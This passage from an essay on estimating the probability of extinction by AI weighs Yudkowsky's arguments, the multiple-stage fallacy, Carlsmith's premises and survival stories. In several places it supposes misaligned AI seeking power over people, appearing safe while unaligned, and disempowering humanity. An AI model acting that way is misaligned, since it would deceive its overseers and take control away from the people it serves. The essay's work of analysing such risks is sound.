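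Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that people can't precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are. He also puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. The two claims are consistent if the outcome of the system's actions is easier to predict than the actions themselves.

So unpredictability alone doesn't refute the claim. But both of Yudkowsky's examples depend, as he acknowledges, on knowing what someone wants. He can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows that Kasparov wants to, and the passenger knows that the driver wants to get them to their flight. The extinction argument starts from the premise that nobody will know what a superintelligence wants. A passenger who had no idea where the driver was going couldn't predict the airport, but they might still predict a stop for fuel. Yudkowsky needs this second kind of prediction, since he thinks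 an AI with almost any goal would want energy and materials. That's a reasonable expectation, but it takes a good deal more to show that an AI would kill everyone in getting them.

The rules of chess also fix several things that are uncertain in the real case. Chess has two players, who can't both win. But people and AIs might not form two sides. If an AI did win, it might simply own more than everyone else, and even the most lopsided victory could leave survivors.

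*When do brains beat brawn in chess*, another LessWrong post, reports an amateur's experiment to find out how big an advantage skill can overcome. The post uses standard ratings to put the amateur's chance in an even game against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at 1 in 1.3 million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, it couldn't reliably win. The post concludes that being much cleverer isn't always enough, and that the argument "the AI will think of something" would have been just as persuasive about Stockfish, and wrong.

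Several readers objected that Stockfish assumes its opponent will play perfectly, so it never sets the traps a strong human player would set for a weak one. Later results supported them. Programmers trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically to beat people while missing pieces. In December 2025, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reported that these programs were beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games despite starting without a rook. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even against Leela without its queen. By March 2026, the project was offering a prize to titled players who could come out ahead, with at least ten wins, against Leela without either knight in games with three minutes per side. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) predicted that only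 someone at about the level of the world's elite would succeed.

This should make people more cautious about assuming that humanity's head start in land, weapons and numbers will protect it. An experiment had mostly shown the limits of one program, though it seemed to show the limits of intelligence. But the games also show how little anyone could have predicted just from knowing that one player is much smarter. The results depended on which pieces were missing, how long the players had and what the program had learned about human mistakes. People found this out by playing the Leela programs, which had played over a million games by early December 2025.

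The conclusion would have been different for some other games. One reader of the chess post pointed out that anyone can draw at tic-tac-toe against any opponent, however intelligent. The reader thought the real world was at the opposite extreme, so complex that people are like small children who have only just learned the rules. Someone else replied that complexity can also cancel the advantage of intelligence, since a genius would be about as bad as the rest of us at predicting the weather on a given day next year. Both were guessing how much intelligence would matter in conflicts between people and AIs, as everyone else is.

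### What could justify so much confidence

People are often right to be nearly certain about things that haven't happened yet. Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, because it would violate the laws of physics. An amateur will lose an even game to Stockfish, and we know this from the results of millions of games between players with unequal ratings.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe two ways to support a risk estimate. It can be based on similar past cases, as when an insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, or on a reliable theory of how the thing works. Estimates of asteroid risk use some of both. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency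 falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often large impacts happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such theory, so estimates of its probability are guesses expressed as numbers. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on them.

Estimates of AI risk have no large statistical trials behind them, but people sometimes have to act without such evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk and public debate, uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986 although engineers had warned against flying. Those engineers had no large trials either. According to the paper, their case differs from AI in degree, and rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable in any decision where doing nothing is one of the options. An engineer needs much less evidence to justify saying "there's a serious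 chance this will fail" than to justify saying "this will fail, 99 to 1."

With no past cases to draw on, the near-certain view relies on a general argument from the speed of machines, the uncertain results of training and the usefulness of resources. It is hard to deny that these points make the danger credible, but they do not show how often a superintelligence would spare humanity. Someone could accept all three and still have no idea whether it would happen in one case in three or one in three hundred.

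Yudkowsky's 2008 post includes a test for how strong a prediction should be. He imagines Nature answering his clever analysis with "So what?" and asks himself how indignant he would feel. He would feel very indignant if Mars began to orbit the Sun in squares, because he has extremely strong reasons to expect otherwise. His somewhat milder example is waking up to find banks charging negative interest on loans. A reader replied that this had already happened, at least briefly, and linked to a *New York Times* story.

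### Doubt about the argument itself

Suppose someone finds the extinction argument convincing, and thinks that if it is sound, superintelligence would be 99% likely to kill everyone. They can't simply adopt 99% as their own credence, because they might be wrong to find the argument convincing. They need to allow for three quantities:

- *c* is how much they trust the argument, as a probability that it is sound.
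- *m* is the risk of extinction if the argument is sound.
- *f* is the fallback risk, the chance of extinction if the argument is unsound.

Their credence is then an average of the two risks, weighted by how much they trust the argument:

credence = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

In this example, *m* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.8, which leaves a one-in-five chance of a serious flaw. If the fallback risk is 50%, the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. If the fallback risk is 5%, the overall risk is about 80%. Both results are alarming but fall short of the 95% threshold for the near-certainty claim. The table gives the results for other values, with *m* still at 0.99.

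| Trust in the argument (*c*) | Fallback risk 5% | Fallback risk 20% | Fallback risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 43% | 52% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 0.96 | 95% | 96% | 97% |

With a fallback risk of 5%, a credence of 95% requires a *c* of about 0.96. The believer can then allow only one chance in 25 that something important is wrong with the argument, even though it is about minds nobody has built and well-informed people dispute nearly every premise. The other way to reach 95% is with a high fallback risk; if it is 80%, a *c* of 0.79 is enough. But this means holding, much as Kendiukhov does, that superintelligence would probably kill everyone even if the main reasons for thinking so were mistaken. A fallback risk that high needs a separate argument.

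Higher figures require a far more reliable argument. Even if an argument would make extinction completely certain if sound, it could support Yampolskiy's 99.99% with a fallback risk of 5% only if the chance of a flaw were no more than about 1 in 9,500. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is higher. With the same 5% fallback, an argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the best end of that range, would support at most about 99.9%.

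Very able people have also been confidently wrong for reasons they could not have suspected. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. As Ord and colleagues explain, nobody then knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth. Kelvin could not have found the mistake by rechecking his calculations.

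There are a couple of ways to misuse the formula. One is to apply it to a number that already includes the speaker's doubts. If Yudkowsky means that he is 95% sure after allowing for the chance that he has misjudged the whole subject, then discounting his figure again counts that doubt twice. In that case a critic has to argue that his allowance was too small. The other is to imagine that an argument must be either perfect or worthless. A flaw might lower the risk from 99% to 70% and leave much of the argument standing, and someone who expects flaws of that kind should use a higher *f*. (Arguments with several steps give doubt more places to enter, which is a problem of its own.)

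The table also shows where most of the disagreement lies. With trust in the argument at 0.8, changing the fallback risk from 5% to 50% raises the result by only nine points. Cutting that trust from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers it by between 19 and 37 points, depending on the fallback risk. Examining the premises will therefore help people judge whether extinction is 80% or 40% likely more than discussing how unpredictable the future is.

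### The same sum for claims of safety

Ord and colleagues devised this kind of calculation to deal with the opposite mistake. Suppose a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe. The report looks very solid, so we assume only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

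Extra uncertainty could lower a middling estimate of risk as easily as raise it. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so nearly any mistake will mean that the real risk is higher. Ord and colleagues note that the reverse holds for extremely high estimates, which doubt can only lower.

Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper, recounts a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had worked on the question, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper points out that the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater than the number itself. This doesn't prove the collider was dangerous. The physicists had a better defense than any single tiny number, because they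 gave three arguments in sequence, and all three would have to be wrong for the Earth to be in danger. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should still be unable to shed their electric charge, and then the black holes made naturally by cosmic rays would be dangerous too. If both of those arguments are wrong, the survival of very dense stars shows that any black hole would grow too slowly to matter.

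The same calculation applies to an optimist about AI. An optimist might have an argument that the chance of extinction is one in a million, perhaps because machines will always depend on people to keep the power on. If they are 90% sure the argument is sound and put the risk at 5% if it isn't, their overall risk is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times their original estimate. To lower it to 0.1%, they would have to be 98% sure of the argument. If they put the risk at 50% rather than 5% should the argument be unsound, they would need to be 99.8% sure.

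In one respect, doubt weakens the optimist's case more than the pessimist's. A one-in-five chance that the pessimist's argument is wrong lowers a 99% risk of extinction to about 80%, which most people would find about as frightening. But if the optimist's argument has even a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a risk that most people would ignore becomes one that no airline would be allowed to take with its passengers.

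### Where the fallback risk could come from

If the main argument fails, the obvious replacement is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. But it is hard to decide which cases are comparable, and Alexander gives two comparisons that lead to opposite answers. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But he also counts about a dozen times when an intelligent species gave rise to a smarter one, and each time the new species wiped out the old one, which suggests a rate near 100%. LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander thinks the only good option is to stay out of it.

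Even a perfect record doesn't justify a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for the next case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested adding one imaginary case of each outcome before working out the rate. A hundred harmless inventions then give a risk of 1 in 102, or about 1%, while a dozen displaced species give 13 in 14, or about 93%. So the list of inventions doesn't support a risk of one in a million, and the list of species doesn't quite support the 95% in the near-certainty claim. These figures are only a rough guide to how much a dozen or a hundred cases can show, because Laplace's correction starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, which ignorance can't justify.

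The lists themselves are open to question. Printing presses and steam engines didn't have goals, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about a system that has them. The species are a closer match because they had goals, but they competed over many thousands of years, and it isn't clear that the newcomers always killed off the older species. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and many living people carry some of their DNA. Humans have wiped out many species, but many more survive, including some, like rats, that humans have tried hard to get rid of. None of the species on the list designed its successor or influenced what it would want.

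Counting the harm that AI has done so far doesn't help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal observes that deaths from AI are too few to show a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low risk. But that trend would describe present AI, and the worry is about much more powerful AI.

A sensible fallback estimate therefore has to be a judgment. It should be well above the rate for ordinary inventions, because the claim assumes that somebody has built something far more capable than any human. Even if the AI doesn't have the strange goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, people could use it for war or terrorism. A figure close to 100% seems equally hard to defend once the argument for it has failed. Anything from 5% to 50% looks defensible, and nobody has a method for narrowing that range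 much.

### Failed prophecies and missing witnesses

Sceptics often use a different base rate, the record of people who predicted the end of the world. The American preacher William Miller convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by October 22, 1844, and Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, announced Judgment Day for May 21, 2011. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Sceptics ask why anybody should listen to the next such prediction when all the earlier ones have failed.

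Anyone who looks back at past forecasts of their civilization's extinction will find that they all failed, because nobody survives to record a correct one. Imagine a million civilizations that each hear twenty such forecasts, each with a 50% chance of coming true. On average, about one civilization will survive them all, and its historians will record twenty failures. Now imagine a million civilizations whose forecasters were all cranks. All million survive, and their historians record the same twenty failures. The historians can't tell from this record which kind of forecaster they had. Their own survival might be evidence that the forecasters were cranks, since it would be very unlikely if the forecasters had been any good. But philosophers disagree about how far people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way.

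Physicists have had the same problem. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, its safety report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that any observer, even one in a very dangerous universe, would find that their own planet had survived. Ord and colleagues note that the collider had been running for five years by then. Tegmark and Bostrom used evidence about when planets form to fix the argument, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

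Failed predictions still count for something. Ehrlich predicted famines, which would have left many witnesses, so his failure counts fully against him. Someone who keeps predicting smaller disasters that don't happen deserves less trust about the largest one. Miller and Camping got their dates from the Bible, so their failures are evidence against that method but little evidence about an argument based on how engineers train computers.

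A bet in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post is one-sided in the same way. A commenter using the name Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying attention to its friendliness, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky took $10 from Unknown and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. The odds suggest great confidence, though Yudkowsky also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds such an AI. If somebody does build one and he is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it, so the only result anyone could observe after it is built is that he lost.

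### A fear that physicists could check

One earlier fear of extinction by technology came from scientists with a definite mechanism in mind. In 1942, while American physicists were studying how to design an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, the reaction would spread, and the whole atmosphere would burn. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was extremely unlikely. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that the reactions could supply to a patch of hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at every temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

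Physicists didn't need a base rate to judge whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The answer depended on which of two quantities was larger, and they knew enough about both to compare them. If the comparison had gone the other way, they could reasonably have been almost certain of catastrophe, even though no such catastrophe had happened before. The extinction argument can't yet rely on a similar comparison, because nobody can measure how strongly training pushes an AI toward goals that people could live with, or calculate how strong that push would need to be.

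Even a calculation can leave something out. On March 1, 1954, weapons designers from Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb known as Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. Ord and colleagues recount that the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

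## Splitting the claim into steps and multiplying

Without a physical calculation like the one about the atmosphere, people who want a number for extinction by AI usually break the route to it into steps, estimate each step, and multiply. For three steps the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here P(B given A) is the conditional probability of B once A has happened. Suppose a jar holds a hundred jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and you don't know which. The chance that the first one you take out is blue is one in three. If it is blue, the other ninety-nine must be too, so the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans is also one in three. Someone who ignored the word "given" and multiplied a third by itself a hundred times would get about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ instead. Nobody disputes the rule, but problems arise from the numbers people put into it.

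Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who expects alignment to happen more or less by default, used the rule in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe, and estimated how likely each was to do so if the ones before it hadn't. Written as steps towards doom, his estimates look like this:

| Step | Chance, given the steps above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
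| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near-miss frightens people into shutting AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

So he puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He considers this very optimistic by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but still thinks you are much more likely to die this way than in a car crash.

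He also used the method to argue against near-certainty. If each of the five steps were 90% likely, all five together would be only 59% likely, and at 80% each the total would be about one in three. Each step would have to be about 99.8% likely for the total to reach 99%, and about 99% likely for it to reach even 95%.

The book's claim assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so it should be compared with his total without the first step, which is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.9%, instead of 2.6%. For that total to reach 95%, the four remaining steps would have to be about 98.7% likely each.

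### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this kind of reasoning altogether, and says in a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that he has never used it. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the time Trump, the eventual nominee, had passed four of the stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would win the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

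One surprising result doesn't show that 1.6% was unreasonable, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence that it was. In Silver's calculation, passing the first four stages didn't improve Trump's chances at the last two, although a candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than he looked.

Yudkowsky calls this failure to update on the earlier steps the most important of three errors. He thinks even people who know the rule make it, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than living through one. Harms gives an example of the error in his reply to Bentham's Bulldog. To survive superintelligence for the next hundred years, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. If they give every year the same chance,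 the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of doom. But people who had lived alongside superintelligences for decades would have very good evidence that they could go on doing so, so their chance of surviving one more year should be well above 99%.

According to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog made a similar mistake by counting some reasons for hope twice. One reason he gives for thinking researchers will solve alignment is that they can shape an AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behavior they want. But he had already counted reinforcement learning in the previous step, and the estimate for better methods is supposed to assume that it didn't work.

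Updating properly could change his answer a lot. If ordinary training had failed to align a superintelligence, we would know that alignment is harder than he expects, and perhaps that the AI can look safe when it isn't. We might reasonably raise the chance that better methods also fail from 30% to 70%, and the chance that nobody shuts the AI down from 40% to 80%. The product becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 12%, which is more than four times his figure.

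Those replacement numbers are only an illustration, and he could reject them. But however pessimistic someone is about the later steps, the total can't exceed 27%, because the first two steps already multiply to that. Anyone arguing for near-certainty has to dispute his estimate of a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough.

Another error Yudkowsky identifies is overlooking other routes to the same outcome. Multiplying gives the probability that every listed step happens, but the outcome may not require all of them. Besides misuse by people, Harms mentions two other routes. Even if nearly all superintelligences were aligned, a single rogue might hold everyone hostage with a weapon that could kill all life, or people might gradually lose control of their own affairs through competition. Bentham's Bulldog allows for some of this. He puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment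 through other uses of AI at about 8%, so his overall risk estimate is nearer 10% than the 2.6% that people quote.

The remaining error is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose a claim is 90% likely and is split into twenty-four steps. Someone who gives each step a 95% chance will conclude that the claim is only 29% likely. To get the right answer, they would have to give each step about 99.6%, and few people are comfortable doing that. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by adding more steps.

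According to a wiki entry on the *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to commit it because they know how badly calibrated confident people often are. By late March 2016, prediction markets implied about an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Both estimates might have sounded reckless without the markets to support them.

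### The case for multiplying anyway

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the fallacy, because he had explicitly assumed at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought that his steps were less alike than Silver's. A candidate who passes three tests of popularity will probably pass the rest, but learning that an AI is misaligned tells us much less about whether it could kill everyone. And he pointed to an opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story too believable because they forget that every detail has to be true.

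Harms replied that telling yourself you are assuming the earlier steps doesn't mean you have really done so. That's fair, but he multiplies too. To show that a 60% chance of a shutdown was too high, he split it into five things that would all have to happen, from the AI doing something frightening to a more or less permanent ban. He then quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. This is a good objection, and accepting it raises the overall risk from 2.6% to about 4.4%, but it works only if multiplying is not a fallacy in itself.

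Yudkowsky's post also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later) would work for him. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He said he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, but had explained this in a footnote that Yudkowsky might have missed. He admitted that it is really hard to imagine several surprises in a row and absorb their implications, and that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

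Even so, Kaufman thinks the method usually helps. Businesses use it to predict what share of people will buy something by estimating how many will get through each stage of the process. He says this works far better than guessing the final share directly. This success is weaker evidence that the method works for AI, because a business can count the people who drop out at each stage and correct its estimates, while AI forecasters have no record of past attempts to align a superintelligence. But Kaufman is right that Yudkowsky's two examples, Silver's forecast and his own, are too few to show whether the method does more harm than good.

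Refusing to multiply has a drawback too, because it hides weak links. A person who thinks a claim with four necessary premises is 95% likely is committed to giving each premise about 98.7%, or more for some of them, even if they never write those numbers down. If they state only the 95%, nobody can see how sure they are of each premise or ask them why.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI dates from April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AI systems that can make and carry out plans and are powerful enough to matter. He estimated the chance that such systems would seek power nobody meant them to have, and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, an organization that funds research on AI risk among many other things. These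 were his premises and his estimates, each of which assumes the premises above it:

| Premise | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
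| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. It includes outcomes in which people permanently lose power but stay alive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. It also allows for the possibility that nobody builds the systems. If we take the first premise as certain, the result is about 8%.

He later raised his overall estimate to above 10% but, as the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* notes, didn't publish new figures for the premises. If he had become certain of the first two premises and changed nothing else, the total would have been just under 10%, so faster progress in AI can't fully explain the increase. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the list leaves out.

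Critics accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that the worry was real, and had included an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of what would have to go right as well as what would have to go wrong. He had also considered other routes, such as people building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploying them by accident. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half the risk. If they made up half, the true figure would be about 10% rather than 5%. But he wanted to keep splitting claims into parts, because otherwise it is easy to forget how many things have to be true at once.

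He was also unsure of his numbers and thought that anything from 0.1% to 40% could be reasonable, so the 5% is much less informative than it looks. The breakdown is more useful than the total because a reader who disagrees can say which premise's probability is wrong and by how much.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They are philosophers, and they think that people who hear a story about AI destroying humanity naturally complain that it's speculative. So they ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

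- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 10% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The paper calculates this chance for several imaginary forecasters. The last column below shows the risk if extremely powerful AI exists, calculated by multiplying only the chances that safe goals and detection fail.

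| Forecaster | Science stalls | A ban holds | Goals are safe | Detection works | Doom | Doom if powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

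Even the pessimist, who doubts every story, does not reach near-certainty. To get 95% in the last column, they would have to give safe goals and reliable detection a probability of only about 2.5% each.

Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction as "doom", as well as extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, and they look a few thousand years ahead. They think millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be enough to cause it, so the AI needn't be superintelligent. A 66% chance of doom in this broad sense is compatible with a much lower chance of extinction this century.

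The long period also matters to their doubts about detection. They expect AI to keep gaining abilities that existing safeguards don't cover, each creating a dangerous period, and think that over enough time humanity will probably fail to survive one. This argument resembles the hundred-year example but is stronger, because they give a reason why surviving one period wouldn't make the next one safe. The risks do add up if each new ability brings a new danger, but the total could stay small if people also get better at handling such dangers and the risk per period falls fast enough.

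The arithmetic is the same as in Bentham's Bulldog's review, which also multiplies the chances that various safeguards fail, but here optimists have to defend their own assumptions. Optimists who only have to criticize a story about doom can reject it at whichever step looks weakest, but if they have to explain how we survive, their stories are speculative too. For example, someone who is 80% sure that extremely powerful AI will never exist must also be more than 75% sure that safe goals or reliable detection would save us if it did, to keep the overall risk under 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think that people with more moderate views will find it hard to avoid estimating a risk of at least 5%.

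Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the list of survival stories may be incomplete, in which case the method will overestimate the danger. For example, some versions of a world with many superhuman AIs don't fit any of the four stories well. The original paper treats a stable conflict between misaligned AIs as an extreme case of detection and control, but that is a stretch, since people wouldn't be controlling anything. A fifth story with a 10% chance of working would lower the pessimist's 66% to 59%. A list of steps towards doom has the opposite problem, because any missing route to doom makes the answer too low. Trying both methods is therefore a good idea, and a large gap between the answers suggests that one of the lists is missing something important.

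Pessimists can commit the multiple-stage fallacy too if they split survival into steps. Kendiukhov's argument that people have to solve many hard, independent problems has this form. If there were 24 such problems and a 95% chance of solving each, humanity would have only a 29% chance of surviving. But the problems may not be independent. A method that gave an AI goals we could live with might solve most of them at once, and a civilization that had solved the first 20 would probably be good at solving the rest.

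### Why the mean and not the median

Most people who do one of these calculations are unsure of their numbers, so they get a range of possible answers that they have to combine into one credence. The right way is to take the mean, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 60%, depending on facts you don't know. The median, or middle value, is 2%, but the mean is 21%. To see why the mean is right, imagine three hundred civilizations, a hundred facing each level of risk. On average, 1 + 2 + 60 = 63 of them would perish, which is 21%. If you don't know which level of risk your own civilization faces, your credence that it will perish should also be 21%.

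*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a much lower answer by using a different kind of average. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI if somebody invents AGI, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The headline estimate of 1.6% is their geometric mean, which gives a few very high values much less weight than the ordinary mean does.

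Many of the results are low because high answers on other steps can't offset a single low one. If four steps each have a 60% chance and the next has 10%, the total is about 1.3%. A later step with a 100% chance leaves the total at 1.3%, and anything less lowers it. The essay is right about this and about the fact that many calculations ignore it.

But 1.6% is too low to be the credence that follows from these results. About 5% of them put the risk at 50% or more, and those alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the mean. The essay says that a simple average would be perhaps 15%. Its author relied partly on some evidence that geometric averages work well for combining different people's forecasts. But once someone has decided how likely each level of risk is, their credence is the ordinary mean.

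The median is instead useful for judging whether the risk is more likely to be above or below some level. The spread can matter too. Suppose one bad electrician wired a fifth of the houses in a town, and those houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire this year, while the others have a 1% chance. The median house is quite safe, but an insurer who doesn't know who wired yours should assume a risk of nearly 11%. Finding out who wired it would help, because you might want to move out or might have little to worry about. Similarly, the essay recommends more research to learn whether we live in a high-risk world or a low-risk one.

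Mixing different people's answers causes a further problem, which the author admits. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 90% chance each, and another gives both steps 10%. Their own totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers to each step first gives 50% twice, for a total of only 25%. Picking each answer at random from the two experts also gives 25% on average, because half the picks combine a gloomy answer on one step with a cheerful answer on the other. Real forecasters are often gloomy or cheerful throughout. Among the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own numbers, 13 of the 15 pairs of steps had a positive correlation, although with so few reviewers this is only weak evidence.

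### Checks to run on any such calculation

None of these checks requires special knowledge of AI, and together they take perhaps half an hour.

- Take out any step that the claim already assumes. Harms would remove Bentham's Bulldog's step about near-misses as well as the first one, since a ban is compatible with the book's claim. Without it, the 2.9% becomes 7.2%. That is still very far from 95%, so this isn't the main disagreement.

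- At each step, describe the world in which all the earlier ones have happened, and ask what people there would have learned. Cross out any reason for hope that has already failed.

- Combine neighboring steps and see whether you still believe the answer. Two 70% chances of alignment, one after the other, amount to being 91% sure that somebody will align superintelligence in time. A reader who would never say that outright should lower one of them. Harms would reduce the whole calculation to two stages, whether we build superintelligence and whether things go well if we do.

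- Estimate the whole thing directly as well. The people surveyed for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* put the risk at 23% when asked for it outright, but their answers to the separate steps multiplied to 19%. For those who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. This doesn't show which method is better, but a much bigger gap would be a reason to look for a missing route or a badly chosen number.

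- Add a line for routes that nobody has thought of, both to doom and to survival.

- Change the number that people disagree about most. If ordinary training has a 90% chance of failing instead of 30%, and everything else stays the same, Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% triples to 7.8%.

- Do the multiplication again yourself. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four survival stories a chance of between 5% and 25%, and they put the resulting risk of doom at between 24% and 81%. The upper figure is correct. But four stories with a 25% chance each leave a 32% risk, and 24% is what five would leave.

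## What forecasters and experts say, and how far to trust them

Most people who state a p(doom) have never published a calculation behind it. Researchers surveying informed people usually ask only for the final number, and the answers range from well under 1% to more than 50%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because researchers ask different people different questions.

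The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They also estimated this chance under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by then, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. Its overall figures come from a later post by the institute, *Automating Catastrophic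 Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Overall | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
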